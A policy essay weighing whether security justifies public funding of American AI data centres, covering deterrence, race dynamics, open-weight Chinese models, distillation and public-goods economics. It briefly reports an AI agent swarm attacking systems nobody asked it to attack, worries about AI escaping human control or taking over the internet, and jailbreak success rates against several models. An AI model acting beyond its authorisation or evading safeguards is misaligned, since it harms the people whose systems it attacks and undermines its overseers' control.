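The weakness of this kind of deterrence is that it is hard to know when to attack. During the Cold War a missile launch was unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model and run a shopping assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to tell these uses apart, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. But inspections require some trust, which deterrence is supposed to work without.

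The scheme also conflicts with better lab security. Hendrycks and colleagues want models protected from thieves, but the same security would also keep out saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and calls that "a dangerously unstable situation". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has likewise argued that the scheme needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

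Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a fuller form of this to provoke sabotage. China's public response to the essay was a ministry statement and some newspaper articles. Covert sabotage would leave no public trace, so this isn't strong evidence against their view, but it gives little support to their claim that MAIM is already the default.

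### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions used to justify an AI race but argue that these are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited war to stop it. AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a project meant to defend democracy could undermine it.

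Keeping the research secret doesn't solve this problem. If China can steal it, China keeps pace and the country has gained nothing by racing, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies Taiwan, where factories make most of the best chips, as a likely flashpoint, and argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

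Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, one's own side first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own side holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Own side races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Read in the usual order, that would make holding back best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

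With these numbers, holding back is better if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same. That is why they think verification can be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing against a restrained rival. If that value were 9, the required chance would rise to one in two. If it were 12, each side would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

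The contest model above is a prisoner's dilemma too. A state that spends 25 while its rival spends 12.5 nets 41.7, more than the 37.5 it would get from joint restraint. Holding back becomes the better choice only if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose an accident would cost each side 100, and one state racing at full speed raises the chance of it by five percentage points. The racer's net then falls to 36.7, less than it would get from joint restraint. The threshold is about four points, so governments can prefer restraint without being very pessimistic about AI, as long as they believe that the danger is real and that racing adds to it. If the rival is already racing and has created most of the danger, a state can still do better by joining in.

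Beliefs about the rival matter just as much. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if America builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad would build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In both papers, the answer depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

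Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. But in 2026 several companies were building enormous data centres for customers, so size alone is weak evidence of intent. They concede that spreading training across many sites would make control harder.

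Katzke and Futerman's argument creates a dilemma for supporters of subsidy. If AI is decisive enough to justify spending regardless of customer demand, the race is also dangerous enough that more spending might make things worse. If AI is useful but not decisive, the race is less dangerous, but the spending has to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They do not object to keeping a general technological lead over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

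### The race as a reason for other things

People have invoked an AI race to justify many things besides data centres, including opposition to safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. A striking American example was a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

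Abiri finds that this argument assumes that a lead lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall. On the first assumption, Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. On the third, Abiri expects unregulated AI to help propagandists and hackers first and makers of biological weapons later.

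The Stanford figure is less decisive than it looks, because a small gap in test scores can hide a large gap in what the models can do when the best ones get nearly everything right. Even a short lead can also matter in codebreaking. The evidence that rules help innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and may not apply to AI.

Still, the assumptions are a good test for subsidies if we replace deregulation with public money. The lead has to last long enough to justify the spending, the money has to produce capacity that companies would not have built anyway, and the extra capacity has to improve security after rivals respond. Unlike scrapping a safety rule, which removes a protection, paying for a data centre lets the government require protections as a condition of funding.

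Abiri also thinks the story of an AI race persists because it suits companies that want fewer rules and politicians who want a simple message. That seems right, but the story could still be true.

### The danger of falling behind

The best reply to the critics is that there is a rival whether or not anyone calls it a race, and that a close race is the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. If Chinese labs are level or just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to make rules. A big lead would give them time to be careful. Anthropic also thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead.

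Anthropic gives some reasons to worry about which country leads in AI. Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK attack, could also find software flaws and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

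This is a serious argument, and a better reply to Katzke and Futerman than a call for victory. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects the contest to continue. A country in a long contest has reason to keep a lead as a safety margin. But a bigger lead gives its rival more to fear, and a rival is most tempted to attack when it sees its last chance disappearing. A two-year lead makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it also makes the follower less willing to trust the leader.

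Anthropic recommends tighter export controls, action against Chinese labs that copy American models by training on their answers, and faster adoption of AI in democracies, rather than a subsidy for data centres. In the contest model, this amounts to lowering China's effective spending. If that falls from 25 to 12.5, America's chance of leading rises to 67% without any more American spending on data centres. The policy also has drawbacks, including angering China, and Anthropic would gain commercially from it because Chinese models compete with its products.

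Anthropic's figures on chips also weaken the case for public money. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio, the contest model gives America a 91.7% chance of leading. Adding 10% to its compute would raise this by 0.7 points, to 92.4%, whereas the same increase would give one of two evenly matched states 2.4 points.

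Anthropic itself says American models are ahead by "at least several months", a much smaller lead than the difference in chips would suggest, so compute is not the only thing that matters. If 11 times the compute gives a lead of only months, 12 times would probably not extend it much.

### Whether China is running the same race

Chinese official texts describe China's aims differently from American officials, who often say it is racing to build superintelligence first. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. The essay calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power, so Beijing evidently thinks the contest matters. But it sets no goal of building superintelligence before America. It calls for AI to strengthen the "real economy", meaning industries that produce goods and services,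 and for developing countries to get more help with computing power and training.

The essay is surprisingly blunt in warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that AI might develop goals people did not intend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and that this could threaten human survival. It asks governments to keep AI under human control at all times. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February commentary in the state-owned newspaper, had already argued that slowing down to lay a foundation for safety was better than rushing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that alarmed Anthropic's researchers.

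*Qiushi* also criticises unnamed countries, plainly meaning the United States, for treating everything about AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and putting their own security above that of others. But China needs American chips, and a government that is behind has an interest in telling the leader to slow down and share. A party journal also would not reveal a secret programme if there were one. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

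China is competing, and its army wants AI. The published texts give much less support to the idea that it is making an all-out dash for superintelligence, the kind of race that would justify almost any spending. They also give some evidence that Chinese leaders believe AI poses the kind of danger that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. China builds data centres with state support, but it could want them for its factories.

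When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one says AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel is useful even to bitter rivals, because it lowers the chance that one mistakes an accident for an attack. But it does not limit building, and within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

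### The labs ask to slow down

In autumn 2026, the people building AI models began asking to go slower, despite the argument that America must build faster. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

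Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their labs, and that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, then try to coordinate with countries like China. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

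None of them proposes to stop. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He believes the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. The contest model gives this view some support. If a country with 11 times its rival's compute used only half of it, its chance of leading would fall from 91.7% to 84.6%. In an even contest, the same cut would lower its chance from 50% to 33%.

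Critics of the November slowdown plan say it would benefit China or the AI labs. Leavy (2026) makes the first argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, who had ruled out a bailout a year earlier, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that existing companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take the warning seriously but should not use it to justify entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The White House mostly preferred speed. In late September it offered technology companies terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

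The labs' position weakens the race argument for subsidy, even though self-interest may explain part of it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief mentioned competition with China when asked about a federal backstop. A year later the heads of the leading labs, who know most about what the next models can do, thought frontier AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. A government that took their advice would limit the pace of frontier training, so it would make little sense to also pay companies to speed it up.

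Public money could still go to compute for testing models or defending networks, neither of which requires developing frontier models faster. The government could also attach conditions to its loans, such as allowing evaluators inside the lab. Amodei's speed limits need legislation, which may take years, whereas a company that wants a federal loan has to accept the lender's terms.

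## Do rivals' open-weight models undercut the case?

Chinese companies will probably keep publishing models that anyone can download, a few months behind the best American ones, whether Washington speeds American labs up or slows them down. This weakens the case for spending public money to gain a lead, because the lead may end long before the data centre wears out. American labs also have to compete with these models, which cost users little more than the compute to run them. That limits what the labs can charge and therefore what they can afford to build. Other governments can also get AI from China, whether America wants to sell it to them or withhold it.

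The Chinese state doesn't depend on publication for its AI capability. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, kept its best model secret, China's army could presumably still use it. The lead over Chinese labs would be just as short if they published nothing, though outsiders would find it harder to measure. Publication does matter for prices and for everyone outside China.

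### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, first scored as high on a general index of AI ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is always smallest at launch. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

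The Chinese lab DeepSeek brought all this to public attention when it released R1 in January 2025. The model's reported training cost of under $6 million left out earlier research and the purchase of the chips, so Grogan (2026) reads too much into it in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* by treating it as a refutation of the idea that frontier AI needs enormous spending. By Raschka's measure, R1 was also 130 days behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. American companies have since greatly increased their spending on data centres.

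Forecasts that the gap would close completely have done badly so far. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used the same kind of look-back measure to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was still 93 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reports that Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about six to seven months behind the best closed models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

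Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises, but the longer gap may be more relevant because serious attacks take a long time.

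Developers' own tests make the gap look smaller than independent tests do. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind in April 2026. In May, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. Developers can tune a model to published tests, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because some testers run open models through outside hosts that degrade their performance.

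For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) found the reverse of Epoch AI's pattern. The model matched an American model six months older in overall ability, and one only four months older in cyber ability. So it isn't clear that Chinese models are weakest in cybersecurity.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |
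| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cybersecurity | 6; 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |

A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are for other models. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

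All these figures measure how long open models took to match an older closed one. They are only a rough guide to how long rivals will take to match the next one, which is what someone deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know. In July AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. But it had not caught up with the newest closed models. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but scored 54.4% against 78.0% on a test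 of exploiting them.

### Copying from stronger models

Chinese labs stay this close with much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

A lab that wants its model to write better software, for example, can send a stronger model thousands of programming problems and train its own model on the solutions. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts. Both methods spare the lab much of the trial and error it would otherwise need to produce good answers. Distillation is a normal technique that frontier labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about labs that distil a competitor's model without permission.

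Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contains the most detailed public allegations. Anthropic says three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of Congress the same month, and that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities of "coordinated campaigns" to extract American breakthroughs. A House committee had just advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against those responsible,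 according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much the copying helped. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. According to the White House memo, distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of an earlier Z.ai model. If Lebovic is right, Chinese labs are adding a good deal of their own work. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a sign of American unease about China's open models, though such unease wouldn't rule out copying.

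A lab can slow rivals' copying by selling its best model to fewer people, but then it earns less and needs more public money. Catching fraudulent accounts is a much cheaper way to protect a lead than building a data centre, and would be well worth the money if it extended a three-month lead to five months.

### What cheap models do to prices

Once a lab publishes a model, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These companies compete, and none of them paid for the training, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running the model. A lab with a closed model still has to recover its training costs.

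The size of the discount depends heavily on which models are compared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general test of text answers and cost 40% less. Willison (2026) quotes another tester's finding that K3 cost $0.94 a task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small, cheap OpenAI model of similar ability, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. American companies already sell cheap models, so the pressure falls mainly on their expensive ones.

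Revenue from those expensive models is supposed to fund frontier development. If businesses can get most of what they need from cheaper models they control, the labs may struggle to justify their prices and the investment behind them, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A lab that earns less can rent less compute, and in a bad case it might default on its existing rental contracts.

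This gives some support to the fourth premise, that the market will build less than security requires. Cheap Chinese models could make a subsidy more necessary but also less useful, because they shorten the lead it pays for.

The owner of a data centre is in a better position than a lab, though, because it can rent its chips to someone running Kimi, and cheaper AI may lead people to use a lot more of it. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips. An American lab could therefore lose much of its income to Chinese models without leaving American data centres empty.

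### What a few months are worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that having a capability before its rivals is worth $2 billion a month to a country's security, and that the data centre needed to get it costs $10 billion. The country breaks even if its lead lasts five months. It loses $4 billion if the lead lasts three months, which is Raschka's figure, and gains $2 billion to $4 billion if it lasts six to seven months, which is Epoch AI's. In this example, the spending is justified on Epoch AI's figure but not on Raschka's.

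Customers would normally pay for part of the data centre, and then the government only has to cover the rest:

| Who pays for the $10 billion data centre | Public cost | Net benefit of a three-month lead | Net benefit of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays for all of it | $10 billion | −$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Customers cover $6 billion | $4 billion | +$2 billion | +$10 billion |
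| Customers cover $3 billion | $7 billion | −$1 billion | +$7 billion |

If open models drive prices down, so that customers cover $3 billion instead of $6 billion, a three-month lead stops being worth the money.

The table favours the subsidy because it attributes the whole lead to public money. If American companies would be two months ahead without the extra data centre and three months ahead with it, the government has bought one month, worth $2 billion. That is a loss in every row, and would be even if the lead went from six months to seven. Since America already has far more compute than China, the data centre may not add even one month.

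A lead also has no value until someone uses it. Armies adopt new technology slowly, as Ding would expect, and an agency that takes two months to approve a new model can use a three-month lead for only one month. Some months of a lead may also be worth more than others. An agency that could suddenly read a rival's messages might learn most of what it wanted in the first few weeks, before the rival changed its codes.

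The case for the subsidy is much stronger if we count all the models a data centre can train in succession over the six years or so that its servers last. If it added one month to America's lead in each of those years, the added lead would be worth $12 billion, enough to cover even the full cost. So the result depends less on how long any one lead lasts than on how much each extra data centre adds to it, which nobody has measured.

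### Unreleased models and faster research

American labs may be further ahead than these comparisons suggest. Raschka counts only models that the public can use and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar.

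This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can be useful, even though people have been slow to fix the flaws. But Anthropic built the model without a federal guarantee, and the lead was useful because Anthropic chose who could have the model first. A government could negotiate more early access of this kind for defenders without paying for a data centre. Chinese labs may also have models that outsiders haven't seen, so we can't safely assume that the true lead is much longer.

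A more ambitious reply is that a short lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research, because each month would then bring more progress than the last. Raschka's scores slightly support this. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo and 31 points behind the best closed model, although each gap represented about three months. Two intervals on one index are weak evidence, especially as the frontier moves in jumps. But if the trend is real, a month's lead might come to be worth $4 billion instead of $2 billion, and a three-month lead would then justify the whole $10 billion.

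The follower's research speeds up too. A Chinese lab whose model is three months behind the leader's can use that model as a research assistant, and if it publishes the model, so can every other lab in the world. The leader pulls away only if its better models and extra compute help it more than copying helps everyone else. That could happen, and it would be the best argument for paying to extend even a short lead, but it would also be the situation in which racing is most dangerous.

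### Who can run a downloaded model

Public spending on American data centres can't stop another country from downloading a Chinese model. The intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer thinks AI's offensive cyber abilities can be confined to well-meaning users, as Uren (2026) explains. Developers of closed models can watch for abuse and ban customers. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, without having to remove them.

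The usual reply is correct that a downloaded model still needs compute, and the biggest models won't run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. But a government or a medium-sized company can rent twenty chips. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

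Some dangerous work needs little compute. One attempt to attack AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though neither model finished the attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do serious offensive work against widely used software for about $1,000 of compute.

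Compute matters much more for large-scale work, such as serving millions of users or checking all the software a country depends on. Even if everyone has the same model, America keeps an advantage in this work because it can run many more copies. This preserves part of the case for data centres, but it supports building them for inference rather than for bigger training clusters. Most inference has paying customers, but defensive work might not, and it becomes more valuable as better tools reach more attackers.

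### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing

Moonshot needs revenue, but Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving away K3, an expensive model, lets the company spread it far beyond its own computing infrastructure and compete with American systems. A company short of chips can't serve the whole world itself, but if it publishes its model, other people supply the chips and it still gains users and a reputation. American export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese openness. If so, a Chinese lab with plenty of chips would have less reason to publish.

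Z.ai has already been more careful with one release. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to withhold the parameters for two weeks while it finished safety checks, and it published them in August. A two-week delay falls far short of a change of policy, but Beijing or the companies could decide that a future model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

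If Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models, American labs would face less pressure to cut prices. Other countries would stop getting new Chinese models, although they would keep the old ones. This would do little for America's lead over China, since the Chinese state would still have the models.

### Should governments publish models of their own?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that if open models are so useful, a state should pay for its own. Switzerland has tried this through a public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and training code (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Most open-weight developers release less. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their data and code, which let other people study or reproduce them.

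Grogan argues for open-weight models on security grounds, because a government that holds a model's parameters can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. A state that relies on a single company's closed model could lose it after a bankruptcy or a quarrel. In February 2026, for example, the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. But a government needs only its own copy of the parameters, so the model does not have to be published. The government could pay a company for a closed model's parameters and keep them in its own secure data centre.

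The better reason to publish the model is that other people would use it. CAISI found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's products, which have contributed to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. If allied governments and companies used a trustworthy open model instead, America would gain some security that the model's developer couldn't charge for. This fits the economic case for public money better than a subsidy for a commercial data centre does, because it is hard to earn a return on a free model. But Amazon published Ergo and Nvidia publishes its models for commercial reasons, so a public programme would have to offer something they don't, such as open training data or a smaller gap with the best Chinese model.

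A public programme also shouldn't aim for the frontier. Publishing the world's most capable model would give away the lead over China and give every attacker a tool that nobody could take back. A model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would add much less danger, because attackers can already download Kimi. Training it would still take a lot of compute, but a government could rent that for a few months instead of paying for a new data centre.

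## When does security justify building more than customers will pay for?

A company decides whether to build a data centre by comparing its cost with what customers will pay. If the data centre also makes the country safer, but the company can't charge anyone for that, the company has no reason to count the security benefit and may build too little. This is the defensible version of the fourth premise, that the market will build less than security needs. Economists have a standard rule for how much public spending this argument supports, and in a boom the amount is much less than the comparison with weapons suggests.

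### What the market leaves out

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. Defence is the standard example. An army that protects a city protects everyone in it, including people who would have refused to pay, so governments fund armies through taxes.

A data centre is a private good, because a chip working for one customer can't work for another at the same moment, and the owner can cut off anyone who stops paying. The only public good it can provide is the security that people get without being customers. Compute that an agency rents for its own analysts isn't part of that public good, because the agency is an ordinary customer and its payments are already part of demand.

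In *Power and Resilience*, Kooi (2024) explains how private investment can produce security that nobody pays for. Countries usually bargain instead of fighting, and a country that would suffer less in a conflict has to concede less to avoid one. Kooi's example is a British arms manufacturer in the years before the Munich Agreement, in which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. If the firm had invested a little more, Germany might have demanded a little less, and everyone in Britain would have gained. But there is no market for bargaining power, so the firm would have earned only the normal return on its machines.

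The idea that defence can justify interfering with markets goes back at least to Adam Smith. In *Wealth of Nations*, he argued for free trade but supported the Navigation Acts, which kept much of Britain's sea trade for British ships. He accepted that they made the country poorer, but thought it needed the ships and sailors in wartime. Kooi agrees that such capacity can be valuable but thinks governments should subsidise it directly instead of restricting trade. Smith also allowed for subsidies to industries such as gunpowder if the country could not otherwise keep them, a condition that is hard for American data centres to meet in 2026.

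*Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, a critique of this approach, objects that economists imagine a benevolent "defense brain" supplying the right amount of defence. It also questions whether state-provided defence is always a good thing. Both objections matter here. Officials would have to rely partly on companies that sell compute to learn how much of it security requires. And if a rival responds by building more, as in the contest model, the security benefit could be small or even negative.

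### The rule and a worked example

A country should build until what customers will pay for the last unit, plus that unit's security benefit, equals its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of capacity costs 10 a year and customers will pay 20 − q for the q-th unit, so 19 for the first, 18 for the second, and so on. Companies will build 10 units, because customers would pay only 9 for an eleventh, which is less than it costs.

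Now suppose that the q-th unit also has a security benefit of 6 − 0.5q. The benefit falls as capacity grows because a sensible government does the most urgent work first. The best total is about 10.7 units, where (20 − q) + (6 − 0.5q) = 10. Customers will pay 9.3 for the last unit, and its security benefit covers the other 0.7.

If demand then falls to 12 − q, the market builds only 2 units. The best total is about 5.3 units, where (12 − q) + (6 − 0.5q) = 10.

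| | Strong demand (20 − q) | Weak demand (12 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Market builds | 10 | 2 |
| Best total | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Capacity worth adding with public money | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Net gain from adding it | 0.3 | 8.3 |

So when demand falls, the case for public support gets much stronger, but the right amount of capacity halves. A government that still insisted on 10.7 units would be wasting money, because the last unit would cost 10 but bring in only 1.3 from customers and add 0.7 in security.

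Customers pay for most of the capacity, and when they pay less, each unit of security costs the public more. This is the main problem with saying that security justifies data centres regardless of demand. If there were no customers, the first unit would still provide security worth 6, but it would cost 10, so the government should build nothing. If demand rose to 22 − q, the market would build 12 units by itself, and another unit would add no security, so there would be nothing to subsidise.

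If the first unit had a security benefit of 60 instead of 6, the government should build some capacity even with no customers. So anyone who wants to ignore demand has to show that the security benefit of the next data centre is large compared with its full cost, not just that AI matters to security.

### A fixed minimum

A government could decide how much capacity the country needs without considering demand if falling below some minimum would cause an unacceptable loss of security. Governments think about missile submarines in roughly this way. Suppose a country needs 8 units of capacity to keep its networks running in a war, and a ninth would add nothing to its security. The government should then make sure that 8 units exist, whatever customers want.

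Even then the public cost depends on demand:

| Customer demand | Market builds | Government must add | Lowest public cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (20 − q) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (12 − q) | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| None | 0 | 8 | 80 |

In the middle row, the government pays only the difference between the cost of each extra unit and what customers will pay for it. This difference rises from 0 at 2 units to 6 at 8 units, so it averages 3 over the 6 extra units. In the top row, the market already provides more than the minimum, although the government would still need some way to use that capacity in a war.

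Several numbers in the public debate could be mistaken for the minimum computing capacity that national security requires. Lehane's target of 100 gigawatts a year is for new energy capacity across the country. Anthropic's target is a 12-to-24-month lead over China, and to convert that into a number of chips we would need to know how much each extra data centre lengthens the lead. Altman's national reserve is closer to the right idea, because a reserve must have a size, but that size should be based on the work the reserve is for.

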